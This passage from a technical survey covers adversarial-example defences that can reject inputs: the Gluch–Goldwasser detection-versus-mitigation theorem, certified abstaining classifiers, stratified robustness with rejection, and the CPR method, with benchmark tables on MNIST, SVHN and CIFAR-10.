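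For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender can trivially turn detection into mitigation by returning the classifier f's answers along with the flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender compares the mitigation's answers with f's and flags the batch if too many differ.

Suppose each batch has 100 inputs. On natural batches, f and the mitigating defender each make at most two mistakes, so they disagree on at most four inputs. The detector flags any batch with more than four disagreements. If an attacker makes f wrong on eight inputs and the defender is wrong on at most three, f and the defender disagree on at least five, so the detector flags the batch. The proof uses the same argument, and the allowed error rates grow only by constant factors.

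Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this one is efficient, because it runs each defence once and requires no search. But a mitigating defender may still refuse to answer, so the equivalence does not show that a detector can be turned into a system that answers correctly under attack.

A purifier that works can also be used as a detector that rejects an image if purification changes its label. This adds false positives, because purification also changes the labels of some clean images. If a classifier is right on 95 percent of clean images before purification and 90 percent after, the detector rejects between 5 and 15 percent of them.

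### When many answers are valid

Comparing answers works because an image has only one correct label, so if two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. When a task has many valid answers, such as writing a reply to a prompt, two good models will often disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for at least one such task, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

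They built the task for the proof. Each input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is itself an input with a level of at least k + √k, rounding the root down. If each answer becomes the next input, levels starting at 100 could rise to 110, 120, 130 and 141. An input of level k carries a short cryptographic proof that its maker knows k different digital signatures. Signatures come only from training examples, so a model trained on more examples can answer harder inputs. Half of all inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still lets a model compute an answer.

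The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model's answers back to the model. If the model learned from K examples, about √K rounds produce an input that is too hard for it. The attacker then encrypts this input and submits it. A detector cannot distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, so it cannot flag the attack without also flagging ordinary inputs.

A mitigating defender draws about √K fresh examples the attacker has never seen, which make its model slightly stronger than the published one. The attacker cannot produce anything much harder than the published model's own answers, so the stronger model can handle any input it receives without having to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Detection fails even if the detector can draw many more examples than were used to train the model and the attacker draws only a fixed number. A later version of the paper gives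 a second task in which the defender's advantage is extra computing time instead of extra data.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist. The first is identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and lets the attacker decrypt enough to check that the model has failed. The others are strongly unforgeable signatures and publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement.

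Gluch and Goldwasser connect the result to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers its makers wanted it to withhold. The theorem shows that a defence against jailbreaks need not begin by recognising them. But the proof depends on hidden levels of difficulty that real prompts may not have, so detecting jailbreaks may still be possible.

### Certified systems that can reject

Some systems with a reject option have survived serious testing. Most of them use a classifier trained to resist attacks and reject the cases it cannot handle, instead of adding a detector to a finished, non-robust classifier.

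The firmest evidence comes from certified systems, which provide a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) adds an "abstain" label to a classifier. Grosse and colleagues had already added a similar label, N + 1, but they trained their classifier on examples from particular attacks. Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained theirs against bounds that cover every attack within the budget.

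Interval bound propagation computes these bounds by replacing each pixel value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then working out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a and b can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The image is safe if the final ranges show that no wrong label can get the highest score.

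*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* describes the training loss:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

In that 2022 paper, L_robust is the worst-case loss without the abstain label, and L_natural is the loss on clean images. L_abstain is the smaller of two losses, one for failing to classify the altered image correctly and one for failing to reject it, so the network only needs to classify the image correctly or reject it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The paper also tries several abstain labels instead of one. Without a correction during training, the network assigned all the adversarial images to only a few of them.

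On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues guaranteed a robust error below 63.6 percent for perturbations of 8/255 and below 67.9 percent for 16/255. These bounds hold against any future attack of these sizes, but the system performs poorly on clean images, with error rates of 55.6 and 66.4 percent respectively.

These results closely fit Tramèr's factor of two. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, with no reject option, had 39 percent robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33 percent at 8/255. Sheikholeslami's system, which can reject inputs, had about 36 percent at 8/255 and 32 percent at 16/255. At 8/255, the option to reject added only about 3 percentage points. However, two pairs of numbers are weak evidence for a general pattern. The reduction is also less informative here because an inefficient method could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby image.

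### What a rejection costs

The usual definition of robustness for a classifier with a detector lets the system reject any altered image without penalty, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that this definition hides a serious weakness. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, although the car could have read the sign correctly.

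One example is CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to give low confidence on altered images and rejects low-confidence answers. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.8 percent of clean images and had 75.5 percent robust accuracy by the usual definition. But for 99.3 percent of the images, a change of 0.02 or less could make CCAT reject them, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working could do so very easily.

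Chen and colleagues therefore add a number α between 0 and 1. A system fails on an image if the attacker can do either of two things:

- cause an undetected error with a change of at most ε
- cause a rejection with a change of at most αε

At α = 0, rejecting an image counts as an error only if the image is clean, as in Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so the measure is the same as for a classifier with no reject option. Plotting the error for all values of α shows how small a change to an image can make the system reject it.

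### Rejecting images near a boundary

Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), turns Tramèr's second construction into a practical system. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and rejects any image within a distance δε of a boundary between labels. For two labels, Chen and colleagues prove that the new system's error at α is no higher than the original classifier's robust error at a budget of

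ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives ε′ = ε/2, which is Tramèr's result. A smaller δ gives less protection but causes fewer rejections. Suppose ε is 8/255, δ is ¼, and every clean image has the right label and is at least 6/255 from a boundary. The system then answers correctly for all changes up to 4/255 and makes no undetected errors for changes up to 8/255.

CPR cannot measure an image's distance to the decision boundary exactly, so it runs ten steps of PGD on each CIFAR-10 image and rejects the image if the label changes. Hu and colleagues' earlier detector did the opposite and rejected images whose labels were hard to change. The two rules suit different classifiers. CPR's rule suits adversarially trained ones, because adversarial training pushes the boundaries away from natural images and makes an image near a boundary suspicious.

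The PGD search covers a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, which Chen and colleagues chose so that CPR would reject about 5 percent of correctly labelled clean images. By the formula, CPR at 8/255 should do about as well as its base classifier at 6.6/255. This gain is much smaller than the doubling of the perturbation radius that Tramèr's construction allows in theory.

The table shows robust error in percent at α = 0. The best alternative rejects images on some other basis, such as low confidence, and has the same clean rejection rate. MNIST detectors rejected about 1 percent of correctly labelled clean images, and detectors for the other datasets rejected about 5 percent. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

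| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best alternative | CPR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 84.9 | 78.1 |

The training budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets, so the larger budgets test attacks stronger than those used in training. CPR helped at both, but the error rate at 16/255 was still 78 percent, so most attacks succeeded.

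These results held up against attacks designed for CPR. The strongest one looks for an image that gets the same wrong label before and after CPR's own PGD search, and it uses BPDA to get gradients through that search. It tries every wrong label and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 it left robust accuracy at 57.2 percent, compared with 61.5 percent under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector. On SVHN the figures were 62.9 and 71.1 percent. Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each dataset.

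CPR's accuracy falls when rejecting an altered image counts as an error, as it does at α = 1. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the attacker could get nearly every image rejected, which cut that accuracy to at most 0.4 percent. Changes of up to 0.03 caused almost no extra rejections, so it is much harder to make CPR reject images than to make CCAT do so. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at α = 1 was at most 45.9 percent.

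### Comparison with classifiers that always answer

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of classifiers that have no reject option. All budgets are ℓ∞. The error rates in the first four rows come from attacks, so a better attack could raise them. The last four rows give guaranteed upper bounds on the error.

| System | Can reject | Budget | Robust error (%) | Effect on clean images |
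|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier without extra data, 2021 | No | 4/255 | 21 | No rejections |
| Best classifiers, 2023 | No | 8/255 | About 33 | No rejections |
| CPR with TRADES | Yes | 8/255 | 42.9 | Rejects about 5% of those labelled correctly |
| CPR with TRADES | Yes | 16/255 | 78.1 | Rejects about 5% of those labelled correctly |
| Zhang and colleagues, certified | No | 4/255 | 61 | No rejections |
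| Zhang and colleagues, certified | No | 8/255 | 67 | No rejections |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, certified | Yes | 8/255 | 63.6 | 55.6% natural error |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, certified | Yes | 16/255 | 67.9 | 66.4% natural error |

At 8/255, the best classifiers of 2023 had a lower robust error than CPR, even though they could not reject inputs. The lowest error is probably even lower today. The comparison is unfair to CPR in one respect, because Chen and colleagues used a small network and CPR can be added to any classifier. Their results show that rejection improves a given robust classifier by several points, but switching to a better classifier can help more.

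Detectors attached to ordinary classifiers do far worse than those attached to adversarially trained ones. At a perturbation size of 8/255 and a similar rejection rate, CPR, which uses an adversarially trained classifier, kept 57 percent accuracy, while the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, which uses an ordinary one, kept about 21 percent. Most of CPR's robustness comes from its classifier.

Newer work still combines adversarial training with rejection. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, and rejects images according to an uncertainty score. Its main test is AutoAttack at 8/255, with PGD as a check. Standard AutoAttack does not account for the uncertainty score, so an attack that also lowered it could cause more undetected errors. In the tests of CPR, attacks that accounted for the detector in this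 way lowered accuracy by another 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on SVHN.
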